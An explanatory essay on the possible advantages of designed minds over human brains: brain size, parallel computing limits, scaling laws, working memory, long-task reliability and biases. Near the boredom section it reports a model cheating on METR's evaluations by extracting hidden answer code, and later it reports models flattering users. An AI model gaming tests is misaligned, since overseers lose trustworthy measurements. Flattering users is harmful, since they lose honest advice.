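By this calculation, a brain could be 80 times larger than a human one before delay became a problem. But only thick, insulated fibres reach 120 metres a second, and many axons within the cortex carry signals at one metre a second or less. At one metre a second, a 10-millisecond round trip limits the brain to a sphere 5 millimetres across. Real brains function with longer delays than this, and a signal takes more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's.

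The planet-sized machine is an equally misleading example if the mind is meant to be fast as well as large, because signals would take too long to cross it. To a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human one, a reply that took a microsecond would seem as prompt as one that took 10 milliseconds seems to a human. For a signal in glass fibre to cross the machine and return within a microsecond, the machine can be at most about 105 metres across, the size of a large data centre. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell notes a similar limit in brains and chips. The fastest nerve signals travel about 10 centimetres in the time of one spike, and signals in a computer travel about as far in one tick of its clock. A bigger machine can still be useful, but its distant parts have to work more independently.

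Larger brains are also harder to cool. A brain twice as wide would produce eight times the heat but have only four times the surface area. Blood carries most of the heat away, so surface area matters less than it would for a solid object, but the body still has to shed that heat. Brain tissue gives off about ten times as much heat per kilogram as the rest of the body, and Cannell thinks the human ability to sweat over the whole skin helped make large brains possible.

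### Do larger brains think better?

Among people, brain size is weakly correlated with intelligence. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people whose brains had been scanned. The correlation between brain volume and IQ was 0.24, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Differences in volume therefore account for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores (0.24²). We would expect someone whose brain volume is one standard deviation above average to score about 3.6 IQ points above average.

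The first scanning study of healthy men reported a correlation of 0.51 between brain size and intelligence. Estimates fell as more data came in, and Pietschnig and colleagues think selective publication still inflates them somewhat. Using different but defensible methods, they got results from 0.10 to 0.37. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports a correlation of 0.276 in a single British sample of 18,426 people. It also notes that men have substantially larger brains than women on average, but that average intelligence differs very little or not at all. Other features of the brain must make up for the difference in volume. We also can't infer from the correlation how much adding tissue would help, because other factors, such as good health in childhood, could increase both brain size and test scores.

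One such feature might be how directly brain areas communicate. In 2009 Martijn van den Heuvel's group found that people with shorter paths between areas tended to have higher IQs. But in 2018 Johann Kruschwitz and colleagues found no such relation in scans of about 1,100 people.

When Robert Deaner and colleagues, whom Sotala cites, compared non-human primates in 2007, absolute brain size predicted mental ability better than brain size relative to body size did. Biologists have often ranked species by the relative measure, which compares an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. Mammals' brains grow with roughly the three-quarter power of body mass, so an animal 16 times heavier is expected to have a brain about eight times heavier. Human brains are 7.5 times the expected size and bottlenose dolphins' are 5.3 times, while oxen's are half. Primates' neurons stay about the same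 size as their brains get larger, so a larger primate brain also has more neurons. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that the human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of its weight, and that its design is in this sense ordinary.

The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is the best biological evidence that adding more of the same brain tissue can produce a large gain in cognitive ability. But it doesn't show how much of the gain came from size, because wiring and childhood also changed, and humans have language and culture.

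Cannell puts the number of neurons in the cortex at about 20 billion for humans, 6 billion for elephants and 37 billion for long-finned pilot whales. He finds it significant that three separate lineages reached neuron counts of the same order of magnitude, and that all three animals live for 40 years or more. On his account, a brain is partly a store of experience, and a bigger store is useful only if the animal lives long enough to fill it. He thinks humans could sustain a brain several times too large for their energy supply because language and culture made it so useful.

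The similar numbers have other possible explanations. Neurons may become too difficult to connect beyond a certain point, or only large animals may be able to eat enough to run such a brain, and large animals tend to live long anyway. The similarity may also be weak, since the three figures differ by a factor of six and Cannell chose the lineages because their brains are large. The right explanation matters for machines, because more electricity would remove a limit set by food but wouldn't supply the experience needed to fill a larger memory. In any case, the pilot whale has nearly twice as many cortical neurons as a human, which is good evidence that neuron count doesn't determine what an animal can achieve.

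### Work that extra processors can share

Extra processors can't shorten a chain of dependent steps. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how far this limits the gain when only part of a job is sequential. Sotala gives the formula. If a fraction f of the work can run in parallel, then n processors speed it up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Suppose a job takes one processor 20 hours, of which 19 hours (95 per cent) can run in parallel and one hour can't.

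| Processors | Time taken | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 hours | 1 |
| 10 | 2 hours 54 minutes | 6.9 |
| 100 | 1 hour 11 minutes | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 hour 1 minute | 19.6 |
| No limit | 1 hour | 20 |

Suppose a job takes one processor 20 hours, and one hour of that work can't be divided among processors. Using ten processors instead of one saves about 17 hours. Going from 100 to 1,000 saves only about ten minutes, and no number of processors can make the job more than 20 times faster.

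John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people who buy a bigger computer usually take on a bigger job, and that the parallel part is usually what grows. With 100 processors and the original 20 hours, the machine could spend one hour on the sequential part and 19 hours on parallel work that would take a single processor 1,900 hours. It would do 1,901 hours of work in 20, a speed-up of 95. A weather forecaster, for example, could divide the map into smaller squares and still finish before the evening news.

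Sotala argues that because the brain works in parallel, at least some thinking must suit many processors. Extra processors could let a mind follow more trains of thought or take more into account in a decision, even if they didn't make it think faster.

Adding hardware may improve results only slightly, though. A chess program that considers 30 possible moves at each turn must examine 30 times as many positions to look one turn further ahead. A machine a thousand times larger can therefore search only about two turns further, or about four if the program skips hopeless lines as efficiently as possible.

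AI developers run into Amdahl's limit when they train a model. In each training step, the chips process a batch of examples in parallel and adjust the model, and the next step starts from the adjusted model. More chips allow bigger batches, but Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2018 that beyond a certain batch size, extra examples hardly reduce the number of steps. They also found that harder tasks can make use of larger batches, which is consistent with Gustafson's argument.

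### What AI gains from more computing

The returns to training are unusually well measured. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted a formula to their errors in predicting the next token:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here L is the average error, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the error due to the unpredictability of language, which no amount of training can remove. Chinchilla, the model they trained to test their method, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text, so its error according to the formula is about 1.94. Multiplying both numbers by ten takes about a hundred times as much computing and reduces the error to about 1.81. This roughly halves the part that training can remove, from 0.25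 to 0.12. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found mistakes in the fitted values in 2024, but with their corrected values the same increase still removes a little over half of that part.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues argue that small gains in accuracy can make a large difference over long tasks. If a model makes a mistake in 1 per cent of steps, and any mistake ruins the task, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps. Halving the rate of mistakes doubles that to 138. They also found that models made more mistakes once their earlier ones were part of the text they were working from. Making models larger didn't fix this alone, but models trained to reason before answering mostly avoided it.

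Hardware alone is not enough, because under Hoffmann's formula a larger model also needs more text to make good use of its size, much as a larger brain, in Cannell's account, needs a longer life. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated the usable stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens, roughly 200 times what Chinchilla had used. They expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Developers can add text written by models, or train models on problems whose answers a program can check, but neither fully replaces new information about the world.

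Yudkowsky's list of advantages includes absorbing new hardware, which today's language models can do only in a limited sense. Developers can use extra chips to run more copies of a finished model or to let it do more work on each question, but the chips don't enlarge the model. To get a bigger one, developers have to train it.

That extra work helps, though it too has diminishing returns. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 took ARC-AGI, a test made up of visual puzzles that most people find easy. It solved 75.7 per cent of them with a modest amount of computing and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much, which roughly halved its failures.

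The benefit of extra hardware also depends on whether a good answer can be recognised. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown and colleagues (2024) had a model repair faults in real software. It fixed 15.9 per cent of them with one attempt each. With 250 attempts each, it fixed 56 per cent at least once, and automatic tests could identify the successful repairs. On problems without such tests, methods for selecting an answer, such as choosing the most common one, stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

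In a contest, even a modest advantage in computing power can be valuable. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained programs to play the board game Hex and found that a program with twice its opponent's computing power won about two-thirds of the time. He compared this to a game where each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two games in three, and by the same rule a player with ten times as many wins ten in eleven. On Jones's small boards, the advantage disappeared once the programs played perfectly.

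Better methods can matter more than any of these increases. In December 2025 ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI test, reported that a version of GPT-5.2 had solved 90.5 per cent of the puzzles at about $12 each, compared with an estimated $4,500 each for o3's best result a year earlier. Most of that saving must have come from changes to the models and how they used their computing, because chips did not become nearly 400 times cheaper.

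## Memory, attention and inherited biases

Extra hardware can give a designed mind more memory as well as more processing power. Human memory is most limited in working memory, the small store people use while thinking. People also lose concentration, get bored and make predictable reasoning errors. A designed mind need not inherit any of these faults, though some may be sensible compromises. Language models already have faults that resemble several of them.

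### Four things at once

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller observed that people can repeat back about seven items after hearing a list once. He counted in chunks, meaning anything a person treats as a single unit. The letters F, B and I are one chunk for somebody who knows the agency and three for somebody who doesn't. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that seven is too high, because people silently repeat the items and group them as they listen. When experimenters prevent both, the number falls to about four.

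Steven Luck and Edward Vogel found a similar limit with pictures in 1997. Volunteers saw some coloured squares for a tenth of a second and then, after a pause of about a second, saw them again, sometimes with one colour changed. They rarely made mistakes with three squares or fewer, but made more and more as the number rose from four to twelve. For experiments that ask about only one of the squares, Cowan gave a formula for the number a person has stored:

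K = N × (H − F)

N is the number of squares, H is the share of changes the person notices, and F is the share of unchanged squares the person wrongly reports as changed. Someone who sees eight squares, notices 60 per cent of changes and wrongly reports 10 per cent of unchanged squares as changed has stored about four squares (8 × (0.6 − 0.1)).

The formula assumes that the brain either stores a square or loses it. Other researchers, including Paul Bays and Masud Husain, think the brain divides a limited resource among all the items, so each memory gets less precise as items are added. If so, there are no fixed slots, and four is roughly where the memories become too blurred to use.

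Practice can make the chunks bigger without enlarging the store. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported in 1980 that a student had raised his limit from 7 digits to 79 after more than 230 hours of training. He was a keen runner and remembered groups of digits as race times. He could still recall only about six letters.

In a passage reproduced by AI Impacts, Bostrom suggests that a mind with a larger working memory might intuitively grasp relationships that people can work out only by slow calculation. An experiment by Graeme Halford and colleagues (2005) gives this some support. They asked people familiar with statistics to interpret graphs in which the effect of one factor depended on several others, which made the problem hard to split into parts. People were slower and less accurate with four factors than with three, and they did no better than guessing with five.

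A mind that could hold more items at once would also need a good way to choose which combinations to examine. Four items can form 11 different groups of two or more, while 40 can form about a trillion.

### Reasons for keeping the store small

Some psychologists think a small working memory has advantages. Elissa Newport proposed in 1990 that children learn languages better than adults partly because they take in only small pieces at a time, which makes the parts of words easier to pick out. Jeffrey Elman seemed to confirm this in 1993, when a small neural network learned an artificial grammar only if he restricted its memory at first or started it on simple sentences. But Douglas Rohde and David Plaut repeated the work in 1999 and found that their networks learned at least as well without such restrictions.

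Yaakov Kareev argued that when two things are related, a small sample usually makes the relationship look stronger than it is, so a person who can consider only a few cases at once may notice it sooner. Peter Juslin and Henrik Olsson replied in 2005 that small samples also make many unrelated things look related, and that the advantage disappears once these false alarms are counted.

Neither argument gives a designer much reason to copy the human limit. A mind with a large memory can choose to use only part of it when a small sample would help, but a person can't expand their memory when a

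 larger sample would help.

### What a million tokens are worth

A language model's nearest equivalent to working memory is its context window, the amount of text it can process at once, including its instructions and its own earlier output. Several leading models of 2026 have windows of a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, which is longer than *War and Peace*. Bostrom's warning about comparing working memory with computer memory applies here too, because the text in the window is more like a book open on a desk than like the ideas in a reader's head.

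Models also perform less well when the text in their context window is long. In *NoLiMa* (2025), Ali Modarressi and colleagues hid one relevant sentence in a long text and asked a question that shared no important words with it. For example, a model might have to work out that a character who lives next to the Semper Opera House has been to Dresden. All 13 models tested had an advertised context window of at least 128,000 tokens, but with only 32,000 tokens of text, 11 scored less than half of what they had scored on short passages.

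Later models have improved, but unevenly. In one common test, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, such as for a poem about the same animal, and the model must reproduce one particular reply. In February 2026 Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged about 85 per cent in conversations of up to 128,000 tokens but scored only 26 per cent at a million. In the same month Anthropic reported 76 per cent at a million for Claude Opus 4.6. The companies ran these tests themselves and newer models may do better, but these two models clearly did not use context windows of the same advertised length equally well.

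Human working memory is probably better compared with what a model can work out without writing anything down. Models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tests in which models had to answer 43 sets of questions without one. Models such as GPT-5.5 had an even chance of correctly answering questions that take people about three minutes, and this time has doubled roughly every year since 2019. When they can write as they work, leading models can complete some software tasks that take people many hours. Models depend on written notes at least as much as people do, although they write and reread them much faster.

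Bostrom also expects machines to have a larger long-term memory. He cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, much less than a cheap phone. Cannell's figure for the capacity of the brain's synapses is a million times higher. The smaller estimate comes from tests of what people retain, so both figures may be roughly right, but a cheap phone's storage exceeds only the smaller one.

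### Do machines lose their place?

Yudkowsky was right to doubt that real AI would automatically be as steady as ordinary computer programs. A chip almost never makes an arithmetic error, but a language model running on it can be distracted by an irrelevant remark. Meghana Rajeev and colleagues found in 2025 that adding the sentence "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives" to a mathematics problem more than doubled a model's chance of answering incorrectly.

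Models can also lose track of a long job. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had models run a vending-machine business, ordering stock and setting prices over many months of simulated time. Even the best models sometimes forgot orders or misread delivery dates, then went off on tangents from which they rarely recovered. These failures did not tend to begin when the context window filled up, so a shortage of memory doesn't seem to have caused them.

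METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced a more general measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to complete tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to AI agents, models that can use tools and work through many steps. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it is expected to succeed half the time. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can keep working, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

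### The half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation for how success declines on longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. If h is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

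Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5). Ord thought this pattern would arise if a task were a chain of smaller steps, any of which could ruin it, and if agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

Ord's model fit METR's early data reasonably well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. But METR's paper put models' 80% horizons at between a quarter and a sixth of their 50% horizons, which is lower than Ord's model predicts. People's success rate also fell more slowly with task length than the model predicts. They completed about half of the tasks that were an hour and a half long. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about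 6 per cent of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20 per cent.

In February 2026 Ord withdrew his constant-rate model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a reanalysis that used a more flexible curve. The curve has an extra parameter, k, for how the risk of failure changes during a task. The risk is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is less than 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table applies both of Ord's models to an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

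| Success rate required | Horizon with constant risk | Horizon with falling risk (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 90 per cent | 2 hours 26 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 99 per cent | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |

For the same 50% horizon, a falling risk of failure means that more of the failures come early, so the agent is less reliable on short tasks. Ord considers the 99% horizon deeply uncertain, because curves that fit the existing data about equally well give very different estimates of it.

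The risk may only appear to fall during a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the rest, so that the risk is constant within every task. It will complete 72 per cent of one-hour tasks. If the same constant rate applied to all tasks, we would then expect it to complete 26 per cent of four-hour tasks, but it will actually complete 41 per cent, nearly all of them from the easier half. Ord pointed out in his first paper that differences in skill between people could make human performance look better on long tasks for a similar reason.

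Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, uses repeated attempts at the same tasks to study how an AI agent's risk of failure changes during a task. Two attempts at the same task will usually have the same result if tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, but will often have different results if those tasks are equally hard and failure is a matter of luck. Zhao analyses METR's data and finds no model whose risk clearly falls during a task. For five leading models in an older set of results, the risk seems to rise, but this depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm. In the newer results, the rise disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed with people. Even a real rise could simply mean that difficulty increases faster with task length for AI than for people.

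The figures for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview don't settle the matter. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute gave the model's 80% horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes. Dividing this by 16 hours gives a ratio of 0.19, well below Ord's original ratio. But a 50% horizon of 9.6 hours, which is within METR's interval, would match Ord's ratio. METR also warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It calculates both horizons from a single fitted curve, so the ratio partly reflects the type of curve it chose.

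METR's repeated attempts at the same tasks give better evidence about distraction. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Lapses of attention should affect some attempts and not others, so an agent that fails a task every time probably lacks an ability the task requires. Distraction can explain some of the mixed results, but it is unlikely to be the main reason agents fail.

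### Long tasks at work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate of the company's own agents on real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The October rate for the longer tasks was higher than the roughly 21 per cent expected if doubling a task's length squared the chance of success. The kind of work mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. People's attention wanders during work like monitoring, so a machine's steadiness may already be useful there.

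The range is even wider across kinds of software work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the 50% horizon on one class of software task seems to be about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. An agent that can easily check its work can find and correct mistakes, so a single error needn't ruin a long job.

Agents are weaker where success is hard to check. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and so exaggerate what AI can do in messier real work. METR has begun adding longer and more open-ended tasks to address this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes the capabilities relevant to AI R&D as harder to measure than before. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot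 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. These results suggest that judgement now limits AI agents more than stamina does.

### Boredom and fatigue

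A taste for sugar and fat was useful when food was scarce but is unhelpful where food is plentiful. It is a typical example of what Yudkowsky called misoptimization. He wrote that if people could edit their own source code, they would enjoy the treadmill and have "a volume control on 'boredom' at tax time".

Boredom measurably impairs human attention. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a dial in regular steps and occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed more of the double jumps after the first half-hour of a two-hour session. The task resembled the work of wartime radar operators, for whom missing a signal could be serious.

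But boredom is also useful. Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013 that feelings of boredom and mental effort signal that a person could be doing something more worthwhile. A machine with limited resources also has to decide when to switch to something else. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues tested learning programs that were rewarded for finding things they couldn't predict. When the researchers put a television showing random pictures in a maze, the program kept watching it and explored the maze much more slowly. It needed something like boredom to make it move on. As with distractibility, a designer would do better to adjust the signal than to remove it.

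Fatigue may be partly physical. Antonius Wiehler and colleagues reported in 2022 that a day of demanding mental work left more glutamate, a signalling chemical, in part of the front of the brain than a day of easier work did. Sotala mentions two ways a copied human brain might avoid tiredness. Its operators could save a copy while it was rested and restore that copy whenever it got tired, or they could edit out the effects of tiredness directly. The first method would lose any memory of work done since the copy was saved.

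Users of language models face a mild version of the same problem. A model doesn't get tired, but a long conversation fills up with old mistakes and irrelevant material. Starting a new conversation clears this away, along with anything useful the model had worked out. A written summary can preserve some of the useful work.

A machine free of evolution's misoptimizations can still acquire unwanted tendencies from training. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

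### Three kinds of bias

Sotala divides human biases into three groups by cause. The first consists of shortcuts that save mental work or rely on assumptions that no longer hold. For instance, people asked how much a company will grow in five years tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has grown so far.

An experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, published in 1974, shows how crude such shortcuts can be. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of volunteers and asked what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25 per cent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 per cent when it stopped at 65. This effect is called anchoring, because people start from a number they have just seen and don't move far enough away from it.

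Sotala argues that limited computing power causes at least some biases, since more intelligent people are less prone to overconfidence and to hindsight bias, the feeling that one knew the answer all along. But Keith Stanovich and Richard West, whose 1998 work he cites, reported in 2008 that several other biases, including anchoring, had little relation to cognitive ability, so more computing power may not reduce them.

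Sotala's second group of biases comes from people's habit of treating other minds as if they were human. Justin Barrett and Frank Keil (1996) studied students who said that God could do any number of things at once. The students then read a story in which a drowning boy began to pray while God was answering another prayer. Many later recalled God finishing with the first prayer before helping the boy, which the story had not said. Sotala thinks people will misjudge AI in a similar way. He adds that an AI might begin with a poor understanding of people, though this seems less likely for systems that learn from human writing.

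The third group consists of beliefs that people hold because they are socially useful. Sotala cites theories of this kind but no experiments. Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele provided experimental evidence in 2019, in a study with 688 participants. After the participants took a difficult test, the researchers told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. Those participants became more overconfident when privately estimating their performance, before they tried to persuade anyone. In another part of the study, the researchers used imprecise feedback to raise some people's confidence, and those people were more persuasive. An AI that didn't deceive itself in this way could have more accurate beliefs, but it might have less influence over others.

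### When a bias is worth having

Sotala cites Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton for the idea that some biases are the best that limited brains can manage. Their claim in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) is stronger. They argue that simple rules can be more accurate than complicated ones even when thinking costs nothing. A method's average squared error in predicting new cases has three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

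Bias is a consistent error in one direction. Variance is the error that arises because a method learns different things from different sets of examples. A simple rule often has more bias but less variance, so it can be more accurate overall when there are few examples.

Gigerenzer and Brighton's main example is a rule called take-the-best. To decide which of two German cities is larger, it checks facts such as whether each city has a top football team, starting with the most reliable. It stops at the first fact that distinguishes the cities and ignores the rest. It often predicted new cases better than methods that used all the facts. A machine with more computing power would have the same problem with small samples, so it couldn't simply abandon such rules. But it might not have to ignore information altogether, because Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed in 2018 that methods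 that used all the facts but gave some less weight could do better still.

In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths propose that people tend to use the mental strategy whose expected benefit most exceeds the time and effort it takes. Anchoring is one of their examples. Someone who starts from a rough guess should keep adjusting it only while each improvement is worth the extra thought.

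Suppose each second of thought removes a tenth of the remaining error, and a person would accept half a unit of error to save a second. The person should stop when the remaining error is 5 units, because another second would remove only half a unit. A mind that made the same trade-off but thought a thousand times faster should stop at 0.005 units. On this account, a faster mind would still have the bias, but it would be too small to matter in most cases.

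Lieder and colleagues tested this idea by varying the penalties for errors and for time spent. As they expected, people adjusted further from an anchor when errors carried a high penalty and less far when time did. The theory is less convincing about the wheel of fortune, because it explains why people stop adjusting too soon but not why they start from a number they know to be random. Researchers can also make almost any behaviour look sensible by assuming suitable penalties after the fact, so the experiments that set the penalties in advance are the strongest evidence for the theory.

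If Lieder and Griffiths are right, many human biases arise because thinking is slow and effortful, so a machine's advantage in lacking them comes partly from its speed. Socially motivated biases are different, because making thought faster and easier wouldn't remove the social reward for believing something false.

### Biases in language models

Language models learn from human writing and show many human biases, though not always the same ones or for the same reasons. Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski (2023) gave them puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In a well-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. As models grew, they gave the tempting answer more often, but the later ChatGPT models mostly avoided it. These models often wrote out their reasoning,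 which fits the view that some biases come from saving effort.

Other biases are more persistent. In 2024, Simon Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 human biases and found each bias in at least some of the models. Olivia Macmillan-Scott and Mirco Musolesi found that year that when models failed classic reasoning tests, their wrong answers were often unlike the usual human ones, so a model can be irrational without having inherited human biases.

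Training can also make a human bias stronger. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared several models with people on moral dilemmas. The models preferred doing nothing over taking an action with the same result more strongly than people did. Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question. The researchers suspect that these biases come mainly from the additional training that turns a model into a chatbot.

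That training may also produce something like socially motivated belief. Developers often reward answers that people approve of, and people like to hear that they are right. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Schwardmann and van der Weele's participants had changed their private estimates, whereas it isn't clear that the models believed what they wrote, but the result is much the same for a user who wants honest advice.

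## New senses and modules, and whether they would make a mind better in kind

More speed, a larger memory and fewer biases would improve abilities that people already have. Yudkowsky and Bostrom also expect designed minds to have abilities that the human brain has no machinery for. If they are right, such a mind might understand things that people never could, or it might only understand sooner what people would eventually work out.

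### Why seeing is easier than geometry

Recognising a chair takes far more computation than proving that two angles in a diagram are equal, yet a person does the first at a glance and may need several minutes for the second. Each eye has roughly 100 million rods and 5 million cones, the cells that respond to light, and sends the brain a summary of their signals through about a million nerve fibres. The brain must then work out a three-dimensional scene from two flat patterns that change with every movement of the head.

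In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom says vision feels effortless because dedicated machinery handles it without using up conscious attention. In monkeys, about half of the neocortex handles only vision. People have no such machinery for geometry, so they rely on slow, general-purpose reasoning. Bostrom thinks an artificial mind with specialized support for engineering, programming or business strategy would have big advantages over people, who have to use general-purpose reasoning for all of these.

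Sotala uses the term "mental module" for a part of a mind that specializes in one kind of information. Modules are efficient because many problems are much easier in special cases than in general. For example, every known general method for finding the longest route through a network without visiting any point twice becomes impractically slow as the network grows. But if the links run one way and never loop back, a simple method finds the longest route quickly. The jobs in building a house form this kind of network, since the foundations must come before the walls, and the longest chain of jobs determines how soon the house can be ready. A module for planning building work could use the quick method every time.

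Sotala adds that a module specializes in a form of information, which may occur in many subjects. For example, the rule that lets someone infer "the match is off" from "if it rains, the match is off" and "it is raining" works for any topic, but only on if-then statements. He also points out that improving a module that designs other modules would have an unusually large effect.

A sensory modality is dedicated machinery that turns raw input of one kind into usable features. Yudkowsky thought its main job was to recognise that something is the same when the signal from it has changed. For example, a white shirt in a red sunset reflects mostly red light but still looks white. He borrowed an explanation from the psychologist Roger Shepard for why human eyes have three kinds of cone. Daylight varies in only three independent ways, according to 622 measurements in different weather and at different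 times of day, so three kinds of cone are just enough to correct for changes in the light. They are too few to tell all natural surfaces apart, because those vary in five to seven independent ways. The explanation must be incomplete, since birds see by the same daylight with four kinds of cone, but it illustrates what Yudkowsky thought a new sense would need to do.

### A sense for computer code

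Each number in the Fibonacci sequence is the sum of the two before it: 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. A recursive program finds the 30th number by calling itself to find the 29th and the 28th, and finds each of those in the same way. An iterative program starts at the beginning, keeps the last two numbers and repeatedly adds them to get the next. The two programs look different, but Yudkowsky wanted an AI to perceive them as "the same piece of code", as a person sees the same chess pawn when it is tilted.

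A person looking at the pawn also sees that it is tipped. A sense for code would similarly need to detect how a program computes its answer as well as what the answer is. To find the 30th Fibonacci number, the recursive program calls itself about 2.7 million times, while the iterative one needs about 30 additions. A good programmer has to see both that the programs give the same answers and that one is very wasteful.

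Yudkowsky compared human programmers to a blind painter who also lacks a visual cortex and has to put down one pixel at a time. He thought this handicap was why programs break so easily. Sotala makes a similar point and cites a 1987 essay in which the software engineer Fred Brooks called software invisible because any diagram shows only a small part of it. Yudkowsky thought that an AI with a sense for code might beat people at programming while its general intelligence was still below theirs, and that it could then use that ability on its own program.

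He did not expect such a sense to be easy to build, because one wrong character can change everything a program does, whereas a small change to a picture usually shows only a slightly different scene. He suggested starting with a sense for simulated billiard balls, then one for a large Go board, and only then attempting code. He also warned that a sense that worked equally well on every possible program would probably be badly designed, because human vision works only on the orderly scenes that people encounter. The theory of computation supports this warning, since no procedure can correctly decide, for every pair of programs, whether they always give the same results. A sense for code would have to rely on regularities in the programs that people and machines write.

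Brain scans fit the blind painter analogy fairly well. Anna Ivanova and colleagues reported in 2020 that reading code strongly engages a network that people use for many kinds of difficult task, while the brain's language areas respond weakly or not at all. But practice gives programmers some of what Yudkowsky said they lack. In 1981 Katherine McKeithen and colleagues found that after briefly studying a program, experts could remember much more of it than beginners, but they lost this advantage when the lines were shuffled. The experts were evidently taking in familiar patterns rather than single lines.

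Reading shows how far such learning can go. Writing is too recent for humans to have evolved machinery for it, yet people who learn to read develop a patch of visual cortex that responds strongly to written words. Yudkowsky's comparison therefore exaggerates human blindness to code. A designer would still have the advantage of choosing machinery that suits code from the start, while a person has to retrain tissue that evolved for something else.

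### What language models perceive in code

Today's language models train on enormous amounts of code and may have developed part of a sense for it, though nobody designed one into them. Charles Jin and Martin Rinard tested this in a 2024 paper, using a small model and a simple language for steering a robot around a grid. The training data included the text of each program and examples of the grid before and after it ran, but never the steps in between. The researchers trained a second, simpler program, called a probe, to read the robot's intermediate positions from the model's internal activity. The probe became more accurate as the model trained, and the model eventually wrote correct programs about 92 per cent of the time.

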